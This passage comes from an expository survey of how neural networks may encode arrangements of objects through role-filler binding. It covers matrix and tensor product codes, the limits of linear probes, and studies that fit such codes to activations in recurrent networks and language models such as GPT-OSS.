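Researchers can also create the missing inputs. *Beyond Top Activations* describes MAIA, a system in which a language model is shown the pictures that most activate a neuron and can then generate new pictures or edit those. Given sixteen pictures of a dot above a shape, it could swap the positions of the dot and the shape and test whether the neuron still responds, though it would first have to generate the hypothesis that the order matters.

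### Naming what a group of pictures shares

Despite these problems, sets of positive examples can help a model put a relation into words. In *Relational Visual Similarity*, Nguyen, Mo and colleagues (2025) wanted to find pictures that share a logic but look different. For example, a row of matches at successive stages of burning resembles a series of pictures of a ripening banana. They needed captions that left out the objects, such as "transformation of {subject} over time". It is hard to tell from a single picture which details are irrelevant, and a vision-language model often mentioned the objects or their appearance. The shared pattern was easier to see in a group of pictures.

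Nguyen and colleagues put together 532 groups of 2 to 10 pictures by hand, had a model write one caption for each group, and checked the captions. They used the results to train a model that writes such captions for single pictures, and ran it on about 115,000 pictures. They then trained another model to place pictures with similar captions close together.

They tested the final model on about 28,000 pictures. For each of 1,000 of these, the model picked the best match from the rest. GPT-4o rated how well the pairs matched in their logic, on a scale from 0 to 10. The final model scored 6.77 on average. Two methods that searched with captions scored 5.33 and 4.86; a model without the extra training had written those captions from single pictures. People also preferred the final model's choices to those of every other method it was compared with.

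The gap can't be due to the group captions alone, because the final model compares pictures through the features of a trained vision-language model, while the two weaker methods search by text. CLIP, which compared the pictures directly without captions, scored 5.91, so searching by caption may itself be a disadvantage. Nguyen and colleagues also compare the methods by their search results, which are only indirect evidence of caption quality.

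Their explanation is still plausible, because the objects in each group vary while the relation stays the same. A group with both matches and a banana rules out "contains a match", much as a substitution test would. If the unit's top pictures showed a dot above a bar, a star above a ring and a duck above a capybara, "contains a dot" would no longer fit. But Nguyen and colleagues chose their groups to share a pattern, and a unit's top inputs may not vary enough to rule out such descriptions. The three pictures also fit "two different objects", and ruling that out would still require a picture of two different objects side by side that doesn't activate the unit.

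## Roles and fillers: binding by matrices and tensors

Example pictures can show that a unit responds to an arrangement, but not how the network stores it. Since the 1980s, researchers have proposed several codes that could store an arrangement in a single activation vector. Most of them add up one term per object, as the plain sum does, but each term depends on the object's role as well as the object itself. The algebra shows what each code can represent, how a later layer could read it, and how many numbers it needs, but experiments are needed to find out whether trained networks use these codes.

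### One matrix for each role

The plain sum x + y loses the order because both objects enter it in the same way. Wattenberg and Viégas describe a remedy called additive matrix binding. The network multiplies the object on top, x, by one fixed matrix and the object underneath, y, by another, and then adds the results:

r = Ax + By

Suppose A copies an object's two numbers into the first half of a four-number vector, and B copies them into the second half. As before, dot = (1, 0) and square = (0, 1).

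| | Ax | By | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene 1: dot on square | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
| Scene 2: square on dot | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |

Every feature now has one direction per role. A dot on top has the direction A·dot = (1, 0, 0, 0), and a dot underneath has the direction B·dot = (0, 0, 1, 0). The inner product of r with the "dot on top" direction is 1 in scene 1 and 0 in scene 2. Its inner product with the "dot underneath" direction is 0 in scene 1 and 1 in scene 2.

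In this example, each role has its own part of the vector. In Wattenberg and Viégas's version, r is only as long as x and y, so the roles share the same numbers. This can fail when there are too few numbers. Suppose A leaves a two-number vector unchanged and B rotates it, turning (1, 0) into (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1) into (−0.8, 0.6). Scene 1 becomes (0.2, 0.6) and scene 2 becomes (0.6, 1.8). The vectors differ, but in both, the inner product with "square on top" is three times the inner product with "dot on top". Someone who picks the larger inner product would conclude that the square is on top in both scenes.

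This is much less of a problem in a large space. If A and B are random orthogonal matrices, which change a vector's direction but not its length, the directions for all the features in both roles will be nearly at right angles to each other. In 1,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have an inner product of about 0.03. The errors accumulate, reaching about 0.1 for a list of ten objects with one feature each. Wattenberg and Viégas expect long lists to limit how many features a network can use.

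The matrices must also scale vectors by similar amounts. Gallant and Okaywe, in *Representing Objects, Relations, and Sequences* (2015), mark positions with the powers of a single matrix M, so that the list A, B, C becomes MA + M²B + M³C. If M doubled the length of every vector, the third item would enter the sum at four times the strength of the first. *Orthogonal Matrices for MBAT Vector Symbolic Architectures, and a "Soft" VSA Representation* (2022) illustrates the same problem with the sentence "The clever researcher saw the large elephant". If the random matrix for the actor has much larger entries than the matrix for the object, the researcher's term overwhelms the elephant's. Orthogonal matrices prevent this because they preserve length, even when many are multiplied together.

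Additive matrix binding resembles the operation of an attention head, which also multiplies a vector by a fixed matrix and adds the result to another token's stream. Wattenberg and Viégas list three differences: transformers include non-linear steps, a single head's output matrix can transmit only a limited number of independent directions, and the matrices may not differ much from one another or from the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. If A and B were both close to the identity, r would be close to x + y and the order would be hard to recover.

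### Tensor products

In a 1990 paper, Paul Smolensky described tensor product representations, which give each role a vector instead of a matrix. The tensor product of a filler vector f and a role vector p, written f ⊗ p, is the table of products of each number in f with each number in p. For vectors, this is the same as the outer product. The code for a scene is the sum of the tables for all its filler-role pairs.

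With top = (1, 0) and bottom = (0, 1), scene 1 is dot ⊗ top + square ⊗ bottom, and scene 2 is square ⊗ top + dot ⊗ bottom. Each table has two rows, one for each number in the filler, and two columns, one for each number in the role.

| | Scene 1, column 1 | Scene 1, column 2 | Scene 2, column 1 | Scene 2, column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Reading each table column by column gives (1, 0, 0, 1) for scene 1 and (0, 1, 1, 0) for scene 2, the same vectors that the two matrices produced.

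Unbinding finds what is on top by multiplying the table by an unbinding vector. This adds up the columns, using the vector's numbers as weights. Here the unbinding vector for the top role is (1, 0), so the result is column 1. In scene 1 that column is (1, 0), the dot, and in scene 2 it is (0, 1), the square. Unbinding can also find where the dot is, by adding up the rows with the dot's numbers as weights. The result is (1, 0), the top role, in scene 1 and (0, 1), the bottom role, in scene 2.

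The role vectors don't have to be at right angles. Suppose bottom = (0.6, 0.8). The columns for scene 1 are now (1, 0.6) and (0, 0.8), and column 1 contains interference from the square. The unbinding vector for a role must have an inner product of 1 with that role and 0 with every other role. For the top role, this is (1, −0.75), as in the earlier example of interference, and

(1, 0.6) − 0.75 × (0, 0.8) = (1, 0),

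which is exactly the dot. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, write the general rule for fillers f₁, f₂, … and roles p₁, p₂, … as

(f₁ ⊗ p₁ + f₂ ⊗ p₂ + …) uⱼ = fⱼ,

where uⱼ is the unbinding vector for role j.

Unbinding vectors of this kind exist for every role only if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Suppose we add a middle role for towers of three objects, with the vector (1, 1). This vector is top + bottom, so dot ⊗ middle equals dot ⊗ top + dot ⊗ bottom. A single dot in the middle then has the same code as a dot on top and another at the bottom, so it is impossible to tell from the code which one was stored.

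Exact unbinding of any filler requires role vectors with at least as many dimensions as there are roles, so two-number role vectors allow only two roles. Zhang and McCoy note that with enough dimensions, random role vectors are almost certain to be independent. Smolensky also described approximate unbinding, which allows more roles but recovers fillers with some error.

### The same code in two notations

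Activation vectors in real networks rarely look like neat tables. McCoy and colleagues therefore flatten the table into one long vector, multiply it by a matrix W and add a constant vector b:

r = W(f₁ ⊗ p₁ + f₂ ⊗ p₂ + …) + b

They call this a linearly transformed TPR. W can reorder the table's entries, or rotate and stretch the vector they form. It also removes a restriction on size. Without W, the activation vector's length must equal the filler's length times the role's length, so a vector of 127 numbers, a prime, would force either the fillers or the roles to have only one number each.

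For a fixed list of roles, this is the same code as additive matrix binding, apart from the constant b. McCoy and colleagues note that applying W to each filler-role pair before adding gives the same result as applying it afterwards. Once we fix the role p, every number in W(f ⊗ p) is a weighted sum of the numbers in f, so some matrix turns f into W(f ⊗ p). If we call this matrix A for the top role and B for the bottom role, the code is Ax + By + b.

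The reverse also holds, because for any A and B we can set top = (1, 0) and bottom = (0, 1). The flattened table is then x followed by y, and multiplying it by a matrix W made of A and B side by side gives Ax + By.

Wattenberg and Viégas treat matrix binding and tensor binding as separate classes. They find that additive matrix binding has obvious parallels in transformers, but that tensor methods don't obviously map onto current architectures. This contrast largely disappears when the list of roles is fixed, because the sum Ax + By is then a linear transformation of a tensor product representation (TPR), even if the network never computes a tensor product.

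Role vectors have an advantage over separate matrices when the roles are not a fixed list. Smolensky's formalism allows continuous roles, so an object at height h could have the role vector (1, h). W then combines two fixed matrices, A and B, into the matrix A + hB for any height h. Without role vectors, the network would need a separate matrix for each height.

In this formula, W preserves the order only if it keeps the terms for different roles apart. If W adds the two columns of the table, the result is x + y again, so a bag of features is also a linearly transformed TPR, though a degenerate one.

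### Multiplying two objects

In a TPR for a scene, each product includes a role vector. A network could instead multiply the objects with each other, so that scene 1 is dot ⊗ square and scene 2 is square ⊗ dot. Wattenberg and Viégas use this version to introduce the tensor method. The two scenes still get different codes, since the table for dot ⊗ square has its 1 in row 1, column 2, and the table for square ⊗ dot has it in row 2, column 1. If we know which object is underneath, we can unbind the one on top, up to a scale factor.

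Multiplying objects gives one feature direction for each pair. These are the features for whole relations discussed earlier, and they are just as numerous, but they are now built from shared parts.

Multiplying two fillers also produces many more terms within a single scene than multiplying each filler by a role, although both involve a tensor product. If the object on top and the object underneath each have ten active features, the role-based code adds 10 + 10 = 20 terms, whereas the product of the objects has 10 × 10 = 100. But the product of the objects has an advantage when a linear probe is used to read sameness.

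### What a linear probe can read

A linear probe can do everything unbinding does. To find the filler of a given role, Zhang and McCoy's probe undoes b and W to recover the table, multiplies the table by the role's unbinding vector, and takes the inner product of the result with each possible filler's vector. All three steps are linear apart from constants, so they combine into one matrix and one constant vector.

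The difficult step is undoing W, which usually makes the code much shorter. In one of Zhang and McCoy's examples, W turns 4,096 numbers into 256, and no method can reverse that for every possible table. They use an approximate inverse, and suggest that it often works because the tables don't fill the whole space. Their sequences have six positions and 20 possible tokens, so there are only 120 filler-role pairs. All the tables therefore lie in a space of at most 120 dimensions, which could fit into 256.

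For the dot and the square, there are four possible towers. The table below gives the score from each of three linear probes.

| Tower | Code | "Dot on top": (1, 0, 0, 0) | Number of dots: (1, 0, 1, 0) | Order: (1, −1, −1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot on square | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Square on dot | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Dot on dot | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Square on square | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

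The first and last probes separate the swapped pair. However, no linear probe can separate the two towers whose shapes are the same from the two whose shapes are different. The codes for the "same" towers add up to (1, 1, 1, 1), and so do the codes for the "different" towers. Any linear probe's two "same" scores therefore have the same total as its two "different" scores. If both "same" scores were above a threshold and both "different" scores were below it, the totals would differ.

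This doesn't depend on the particular vectors. For any matrices A and B, and any two shapes x and y,

(Ax + Bx) + (Ay + By) = (Ax + By) + (Ay + Bx).

The left side of the equation contains the towers with matching shapes, and the right side contains the mixed ones. More dimensions or better role vectors can't help, because the equation holds for every code that is a sum of one term per role. Adding the constant b to each code changes both sides equally.

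The equation also limits a linear probe's accuracy. For any two shapes, the probe classifies at most three of the four possible towers correctly. Suppose half of the towers in a test have matching shapes, and all shapes are equally common, as are all mixed pairs. The best possible accuracy is 75%, however many shapes there are. A probe can reach this by assigning each shape a different number and outputting "same" whenever the top shape's number is at least as high as the bottom one's, which classifies every matching tower and half of the mixed ones correctly.

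A simple non-linear step solves the problem. In the last column of the table, the "same" towers score 0 and the "different" towers score 2 or −2, so ignoring the sign is enough for these two shapes. Directed comparisons such as "more sides than" don't need this step, so they are easier to read from these codes than "same shape". If a probe can read the number of sides of each shape, subtracting the bottom number from the top one shows which shape has more.

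In their experiments on vision transformers, Lepori and colleagues found directions for "same" and "different" in CLIP. The result above implies that adding role-filler terms alone can't produce such directions, so the network must have compared the objects non-linearly and stored the result as a further feature. A network could also multiply the objects with each other. The table for dot ⊗ dot or square ⊗ square has a 1 on its diagonal, whereas the diagonals for the mixed towers contain only zeros. A linear probe that adds up the diagonal can therefore detect sameness, including for new shapes whose vectors have length one and are at right angles to the others.

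### Two towers and a third factor

The same equation explains why roles alone can't distinguish the earlier pictures A (a dot on a square and a triangle on a circle) and B (a dot on a circle and a triangle on a square). If we add up the codes for the towers, both pictures give

(dot + triangle) ⊗ top + (square + circle) ⊗ bottom.

The remedy is a third factor, a vector that is the same for both objects in a tower. With t₁ for the tower containing the dot and t₂ for the other tower, the pictures become:

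- **Picture A:** dot ⊗ top ⊗ t₁ + square ⊗ bottom ⊗ t₁ + triangle ⊗ top ⊗ t₂ + circle ⊗ bottom ⊗ t₂
- **Picture B:** dot ⊗ top ⊗ t₁ + circle ⊗ bottom ⊗ t₁ + triangle ⊗ top ⊗ t₂ + square ⊗ bottom ⊗ t₂

To find what the dot is standing on, we unbind twice. We first unbind with the dot and the top role, which gives t₁. Then we unbind with t₁ and the bottom role, which gives the square in picture A and the circle in picture B.

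The code needs no more numbers than the number of features in the earlier repair, which numbered the towers. Nested matrices can do the same job. With one matrix for each tower, T₁ and T₂, the code is T₁(Ax + By) + T₂(Ax′ + By′), where x′ and y′ are the objects in the second tower. Wattenberg and Viégas describe a similar scheme for trees, in which a parent's vector is M₁ times one child's vector plus M₂ times the other's, and the children can have children of their own.

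The third factor stores the pairing, but a linear probe still can't always read it. Nothing in the picture determines which tower is number 1, so a network might give pictures A and B two possible codes each, depending on which tower gets t₁. The two codes for A have the same sum as the two codes for B, so no linear probe can separate the pictures if both numberings occur. Telling whether the dot and the square are in the same tower is again a test of sameness, this time between their tower labels, t₁ or t₂.

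The two-step search gets around this because it uses the result of one unbinding as the key for the next, which in effect multiplies the code by itself. Transformers multiply activations in this way when they compute the attention score between a query and a key. *Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2026), a conceptual review without experiments, proposes that attention is a form of approximate unbinding, in which queries are cues for roles and the copied information is the filler. The approximation is best when the keys are nearly at right angles and attention concentrates on a few tokens, but Dhayalkar acknowledges that real models often depart from both conditions.

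### Codes that need fewer numbers

The tensor product of two vectors of 1,000 numbers has a million numbers, and a third vector of the same length would make it a billion. Most vector symbolic architectures, a family of codes that combine vectors by binding and addition, keep the result as short as the original vectors. Wattenberg and Viégas describe much of this literature as a "bag of tricks" for avoiding the larger size.

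One such trick is circular convolution, the binding operation in Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations. It adds up the entries of the tensor product table along diagonals that wrap around the edges. For vectors of two numbers, the result is

(a₁, a₂) ∗ (b₁, b₂) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂, a₁b₂ + a₂b₁).

Binding with top = (1, 0) leaves an object unchanged, and binding with bottom = (0, 1) swaps its two numbers. Scene 1 is therefore (1, 0) + (1, 0) = (2, 0), and scene 2 is (0, 1) + (0, 1) = (0, 2), so two numbers are enough to distinguish them. But a dot on a dot is (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1), and a square on a square is also (1, 1), so the shorter code loses the information that distinguishes these two scenes.

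With long random vectors, the problem is noise rather than exact collisions. Hiratani and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Optimal quadratic binding for relational reasoning in vector symbolic neural architectures*, measured the average squared error after unbinding, on a scale where always guessing zero gives an error of 1. For one pair of long vectors, circular convolution has an error of 1/2. The recovered vector may still be accurate enough to identify the object, because its cosine similarity with the correct vector is about 0.7, compared with about 0.03 for an unrelated random vector of 1,000 numbers. Adding more pairs increases the noise.

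Hiratani and Sompolinsky also looked for a better code of the same length. They considered every code in which each output number is a weighted sum of products of one number from each vector, which includes both convolution and the tensor product. Their search started from ten random codes for vectors of 48 numbers and reduced the error to 1/5 each time. The resulting codes had a hidden structure of 8 × 8 blocks, which they traced to the octonions, an eight-dimensional extension of the complex numbers. This advantage holds only for a few pairs; with many, a random code of this type did as well as the octonion code or convolution.

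Adding the filler and the role encodes a single pair exactly, since subtracting the role recovers the filler. This code fails for the two scenes because both produce the same sum, dot + top + square + bottom.

Other codes use vectors of zeros and ones. Wattenberg and Viégas describe a method that binds two such vectors, x and y, by applying a fixed rearrangement, P, to the entries of y. It then compares the result with x entry by entry, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. Suppose dot = 1100 and square = 0001, and P moves every entry one place to the right and the last entry to the front. For a dot on a square, P turns 0001 into 1000, and comparing this with 1100 gives 0100. For a square on a dot, P turns 1100 into 0110, and comparing this with 0001 gives 0111. Without P, both scenes would give 1101. Comparing 0100 with the rearranged square, 1000, recovers the dot, 1100. Wattenberg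 and Viégas call the method elegant but note that it needs extremely large vectors to work well.

Gallant and Okaywe point out that multiplying by a matrix also takes more computation than circular convolution, which has a fast algorithm. For vectors of 1,000 numbers, each matrix has a million entries.

According to McCoy and colleagues, all the major vector symbolic architectures are special cases of linearly transformed TPRs. For circular convolution in the two-number example, A leaves x unchanged and B swaps the numbers in y, so the code is again Ax + By. The sameness result applies here too, since (1, 1) + (1, 1) = (2, 0) + (0, 2). Because all these architectures are linearly transformed TPRs, a good fit between such a TPR and a network's activations can't show which architecture the network uses.

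### Order by relative magnitude

All the codes so far mark a role by changing the direction of the filler's vector, or at least the positions of its numbers. A network could also mark roles by a fixed difference in strength, as in the earlier list that gave the object on top twice the strength of the one underneath. The code is then r = 2x + y, which is additive matrix binding where A doubles every number and B leaves it unchanged. But a feature has the same direction in both roles, so the inner-product method for reading roles doesn't work, and a reader has to compare the strengths of the two objects.

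*Order by Scale* (2025) reports this mechanism in a small attention-only transformer. The network encoded the order of its inputs in the relative sizes of the terms in a weighted sum, although the researchers had expected a direction-based code such as additive matrix binding. Attention could produce such a weighted sum by giving one token more weight than the other. The researchers describe the result as the first controlled demonstration in this type of network, and argue that it challenges the common treatment of features as either present or absent and independent of one another.

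A follow-up, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* (2026), provides causal evidence from the same kind of toy model, whose task was to copy two tokens in order. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the model's activations. In one autoencoder, the strength of a single feature correlated at 0.807 with how much more the model attended to the first token than to the second. Scaling this feature up or down swapped the order of the two tokens in 49.8% of all outputs, and in 77.8% of those for which the feature was active. The feature's strength therefore affects the order of the output but doesn't fully control it.

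As a general code for arrangement, relative magnitude can confuse scenes with several objects of one kind, as can the lists with strengths described earlier. Strength may also record other things, such as how clearly an object is visible, and a faint dot on top could then be mistaken for a clear dot underneath. Neither problem arises when a network copies exactly two tokens, so the toy task may favour this code. *Order by Scale* describes plans to loosen the constraints of its toy setting and look for the mechanism in large language models.

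## Tests for role-filler structure in trained networks

A code with one term per role can represent the dot-and-square scenes, but a trained network may use a different code, or fail to represent the arrangement at all. Early tests looked at behaviour. *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?*, which Martha Lewis and colleagues first released in 2022, tested whether CLIP, the model that matches pictures with captions, links properties to the right objects. The results were largely negative, as we would expect if CLIP represented a picture as a bag of features. But CLIP compares a picture vector with a caption vector, so it could still fail if the picture vector recorded the arrangement and the caption vector didn't. Later experiments by Lepori and colleagues suggest that the image half of CLIP is capable of more, since after further training it stored colour and shape separately and compared objects with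 each other.

Passing a swapped-pair test also doesn't show how a model represents the arrangement, so three studies from 2026 examined activation vectors directly. They covered text, lists of symbols and a board game, but not pictures.

### Substituting a formula for a network's vector

McCoy and colleagues use their method, DISCOVER, to try to reproduce a network's vectors with the linearly transformed TPR from the previous section, W(f₁ ⊗ p₁ + f₂ ⊗ p₂ + …) + b. They decide which fillers and roles each input contains. Training then finds the filler vectors, the role vectors, the matrix W and the constant b that bring the formula's output as close as possible to the network's vector.

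In recurrent networks that reverse lists of letters, the researchers first fit the formula to the vectors that pass from the first half of the network to the second. They then replace each vector with the formula's version and count how often the second half still writes the whole reversed list correctly. The fit rewards only closeness to the original vectors, not correct answers.

The formula could easily fail this test. If a letter's role is its position from the left, for example, the formula implies that

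code(Q M Z) − code(Q S) + code(V S) = code(V M Z),

because the terms for Q in first place and S in second place cancel out. Nothing in the design of a recurrent network forces its vectors to obey such equations.

McCoy and colleagues tried five ways of assigning roles.

| Role scheme | Role of M in the list Q M Z C | Result for the reversing networks |
|---|---|---|
| From the left | second | poor |
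| From the right | third from last | nearly as good as both directions |
| Both directions | second from the left and third from the right | at least 99.98% correct in all ten copies |
| Neighbours | between Q and Z | worse than both directions |
| Bag of words | the same as every other letter | poor |

They then repeated the test with four types of network and three tasks: copying a list, reversing it, and taking letters alternately from its start and end. With roles in both directions, average accuracy was above 99% for eleven of the twelve combinations and 97.3% for the other. The bag-of-words formula also worked reasonably well when they trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, where input order doesn't matter.

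Flexibility alone doesn't explain these results, even though a formula with enough adjustable numbers might fit anything. The neighbour scheme has 729 roles, but it did worse on all three tasks that depend on order than the scheme with both directions, which has only 21.

A formula can fit a network well even if the network uses less information than the formula contains. Roles that give an item's position from both ends include its position from the left, so a formula with these roles would also fit a network that counted only from the left. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge this and say that identifying exactly which roles a network uses would require simplifying the formula until its accuracy dropped, which they did not do.

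### Full stops in seven language models

A language model has a vector for every token but no obvious single vector for a sentence. McCoy and colleagues guessed that the full stop's vector might serve as one, since the full stop is the first token whose vector can contain information from the whole sentence. They took this vector from five layers of each of seven open models: Gemma 3, GPT-2 XL, GPT-OSS, Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1. For each layer, they trained a separate small transformer to reconstruct the preceding words from the full stop's vector alone.

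For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the reconstruction was perfect at every layer tested. The full stop's vector must therefore distinguish "The captain helped the baker" from "The baker helped the captain", which is a verbal version of the dot-and-square problem. The reconstruction was typically entirely correct more than 85% of the time for lists of three to five nouns, and more than half the time for sentences with more complex grammar.

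The researchers then gave the small transformers the formula's vectors. With the roles subject, verb and object, the transformers again produced the simple sentences perfectly. With roles in both directions, they produced the lists about as well as they had from their own vectors.

For the complex sentences, word position fitted better than grammatical role, which suggests that the representation at the full stop mainly encodes word order. The test may favour this result because it requires the words in order, but McCoy and colleagues report that follow-up analyses support the same conclusion. Word order is enough to distinguish the two sentences about the baker. However, a code based on order would not by itself show that "The baker was helped by the captain" describes the same event as "The captain helped the baker".

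On the complex sentences, the small transformers did better with the formula's vectors than with the models' own vectors, which they had been trained on. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS, accuracy rose from 71% to 96%. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the language models follow the formula only approximately and that the formula removes noise. This is plausible, but the formula leaves out part of the model's vector, and that part might not all be noise. They themselves suggest that such deviations could help models handle the less regular parts of language.

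### Replacing and editing vectors in GPT-OSS

The full-stop experiments show what a new network can read from a language model's vectors, but they don't show whether the model itself uses that information. To test this, McCoy and colleagues studied GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and turning sentences into the passive, the present tense or a question. They fitted a formula to each of the model's 25 layers. They then replaced the vectors of the input tokens in every layer, except those for fixed wording, and let the model answer. This took more than 3,000 hours on high-end chips.

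The most successful version gave each token's vector one term for the token itself and one for every earlier token. Each role combined the structural positions of the earlier token and the current one. For example, the vector for an adjective describing the object contained a term for the subject noun, with the role "subject noun as recorded at the object's adjective". With these roles, the model's average accuracy on every task stayed within 2.4 percentage points of its normal level.

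The researchers supplied the roles themselves, writing rules for each task that assign every token a position, such as the second letter in the list called x. They did this so they could study how a network stores structure without also having to discover which structure it stores. A 2020 version of DISCOVER learned the roles itself, but only for recurrent networks on an artificial task. The researchers' inputs all came from templates, and a simple program could have solved every one of their tasks perfectly. Ordinary text is harder because nobody has a complete list of the roles in it.

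If a vector is a sum of terms, it should be possible to change one term without changing the others. For the sentence "The clever doctor helped the lawyer", the sum includes a term for "clever" as the subject's adjective. The researchers subtract this term and add the one for "clever" as the object's adjective. GPT-OSS then responds as if the sentence were "The doctor helped the clever lawyer". Both sentences contain the same words, so a list of those words would not distinguish them.

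McCoy and colleagues tested 31 types of edit, which worked 90.3% of the time on average. Some replaced a filler, such as a number in a sum. Others changed only the structure:

| Edit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Swap two numbers in an arithmetic expression | 97.8% |
| Move a letter from one list to another in Python code | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 89.2% |
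| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 95.8% |

These edits change the vectors of many tokens, because each vector contains terms for the tokens before it. When the researchers edited only the vectors of the tokens they were changing, replacing a filler still worked almost as well, but changing a role worked much less often. GPT-OSS apparently stores a word's identity mostly at the word itself and spreads information about its role over other tokens. An explanation that takes one token at a time would therefore tend to identify the words correctly but miss how they are arranged.

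The edits also show that GPT-OSS relies on more than word order in these tasks. In a follow-up experiment, edits that matched the sentence's structure usually worked, while those that matched only its word order usually failed.

McCoy and colleagues use these results to argue for a middle position in the debate that Fodor and Pylyshyn started. They think networks approximate symbolic systems without implementing them exactly, and they cite the failed edits as evidence. But an edit could also fail because the fit was poor or the researchers chose slightly wrong roles, so the failure rate is weak evidence of how symbolic the model is.

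### Four methods from one fit

Zhang and McCoy used the same kind of fit, which they call a tensor product encoder, to investigate why several other interpretability methods work. They began with recurrent networks that copy or reverse sequences of six numbers. When they replaced the networks' own vectors with the formula's, the networks gave the right answer 99.97% of the time on average.

R², the share of the variation in a network's vectors that the formula reproduces, averaged 0.94. It was only 0.83 for one of the reversing networks, but that network made no mistakes with the formula's vectors, so the variation the formula missed did not affect the answers.

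Next, they fitted sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", built from 77 occupations and five verbs. Three of the models were embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for uses such as search. The other three were ordinary language models, and for these they again used the full stop's vector.

| Model | Type | R² |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | embedding model | 0.94 |
| EmbeddingGemma | embedding model | 0.92 |
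| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | embedding model | 0.90 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | language model | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B | language model | 0.71 |
| OLMo-2-13B | language model | 0.64 |

Zhang and McCoy suggest that language models score lower because their training doesn't specifically reward them for summarising a sentence at the full stop. This may be true, but it doesn't identify what the formula misses. Only the subject, verb and object vary in these sentences, and the formula has one term for each. Unless the fit was poor, the remaining 26% to 36% of the variation must depend on combinations of words. Part of it could be a feature for a relation between the subject and the object. A sum of one term per role has no direction for some relations, as in the earlier example of sameness.

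The fitted formula gave Zhang and McCoy their own versions of four standard methods:

- **Analogies.** If each vector is a sum of terms, then (dot on square) − (dot on triangle) + (star on triangle) = star on square, because the terms for the dot and the triangle cancel. The networks' vectors for number sequences passed 99.2% of tests of this kind. Computing the difference from the formula worked at least as well, for sequences and sentences alike.
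- **Linear probes.** Probes built by unbinding mostly came close to trained ones. For EmbeddingGemma, both kinds were at least 99.8% accurate. For subjects in ModernBERT, the constructed probe reached 89.6% and the trained one 99.3%.
- **Sparse autoencoders.** The researchers built autoencoders with one feature for each word in each role, such as "linguist as subject". These reproduced the models' vectors with an average R² of 0.96, slightly below the trained versions.
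- **Activation patching.** In this method, researchers run a model on two inputs and copy an activation vector from one run into the other to see whether the answer changes. Here the model had to complete a passive sentence with the subject of an earlier active one. When Zhang and McCoy used the formula to compute the difference between the two vectors, the effects correlated with those of ordinary patching at above 0.999 in all three language models.

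The constructed linear probes also did poorly where the trained ones did. In one type of recurrent network trained to reverse sequences, the trained probe for the first number was only 58.7% accurate and the constructed one 57.3%. The network reversed every test sequence correctly, so the vector contained that information even though neither probe could decode it reliably.

These connections between methods are useful, but they are weaker evidence of role-filler binding than they seem. The terms in the analogy cancel in any code that adds one vector per word-role pair. A network would therefore pass the test even if it had a separate, unrelated feature for each pair, such as "dot on top" and "dot underneath".

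The sentence fits can't rule out such a network because they use too many dimensions. For the language models, Zhang and McCoy gave each of the 82 words a vector of 256 numbers and each of the three roles a vector of four. These vectors are large enough that every word-role pair can have a table that is not a weighted sum of the others, and W can then turn each table into any vector. The high R² values show that the vectors are close to a sum of one term per role, but not that the terms have shared parts. Zhang and McCoy suggest that the probes for subject and object use the same representation of each word, because the constructed probes use the same word vectors for both. But with this many dimensions, W could convert the shared word vectors into unrelated ones.

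The autoencoders are even weaker evidence. The one built for GPT-OSS reproduced the model's vectors with an R² of 0.98, while the formula behind it reached only 0.74. An autoencoder receives the vector it has to reproduce as input and can adjust the strength of each feature to match it, whereas the formula can only include a term or leave it out.

### Word-role pairs missing from the fit

DISCOVER can fit a network that stores each word-role pair as a separate unit. To check for this, McCoy and colleagues left some pairs out of the fit and tested whether the formula could predict them.

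Suppose the data used for the fit include a dot on top but never underneath, and a square and a triangle in both places. The network uses the earlier code with two numbers for each role, where dot = (1, 0), square = (0, 1), and triangle = (1, 1).

| Object | On top | Underneath |
|---|---|---|
| Dot | (1, 0, 0, 0) | missing |
| Square | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |
| Triangle | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) |

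In the top role, the triangle's vector is the sum of the dot's and the square's. If the same holds in the bottom role, the missing vector is (0, 0, 1, 1) − (0, 0, 0, 1) = (0, 0, 1, 0), which is correct. If the network had an unrelated vector for each pair, we could not infer the sixth vector from the other five.

The prediction also depends on the three shapes sharing two dimensions. If each shape had its own dimension, the vector for the dot in the underneath position could be anything. A fit with many spare dimensions may therefore predict badly even when the network's encoding is systematic. McCoy and colleagues found that adding a penalty term during fitting improved predictions for new pairs.

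For comparison, they calculated how well a formula could do if each letter-position pair were a separate unit. Suppose a copying network receives the list A M C D Q W, and the fit never included A, C or D in those positions. The formula can place M, Q and W, but the order of A, C and D has to be chosen at random. There are 3! = 6 possible orders, so the result would be right one time in six. This is a demanding standard to beat, since it assumes that the missing letters have already been identified.

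DISCOVER clearly beat this standard in most cases when several pairs were new. For the lists of letters, it did so in every combination of network and task except a transformer that took letters alternately from the two ends. It also did so for the full stops in all seven language models, and for GPT-OSS on every task except arithmetic. Results for some of the small networks varied a lot between repetitions. As a control, the researchers tested DISCOVER on networks whose codes they knew. It predicted new pairs when roles and fillers combined systematically and failed when they didn't.

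This is the best evidence in the three studies against a code made only of separate word-role features. Zhang and McCoy also report an exploratory experiment in which their formula generalised to pairs that weren't used to fit it. But McCoy and colleagues point out that the networks could still have separate features for some particular pairs as well as the systematic code.

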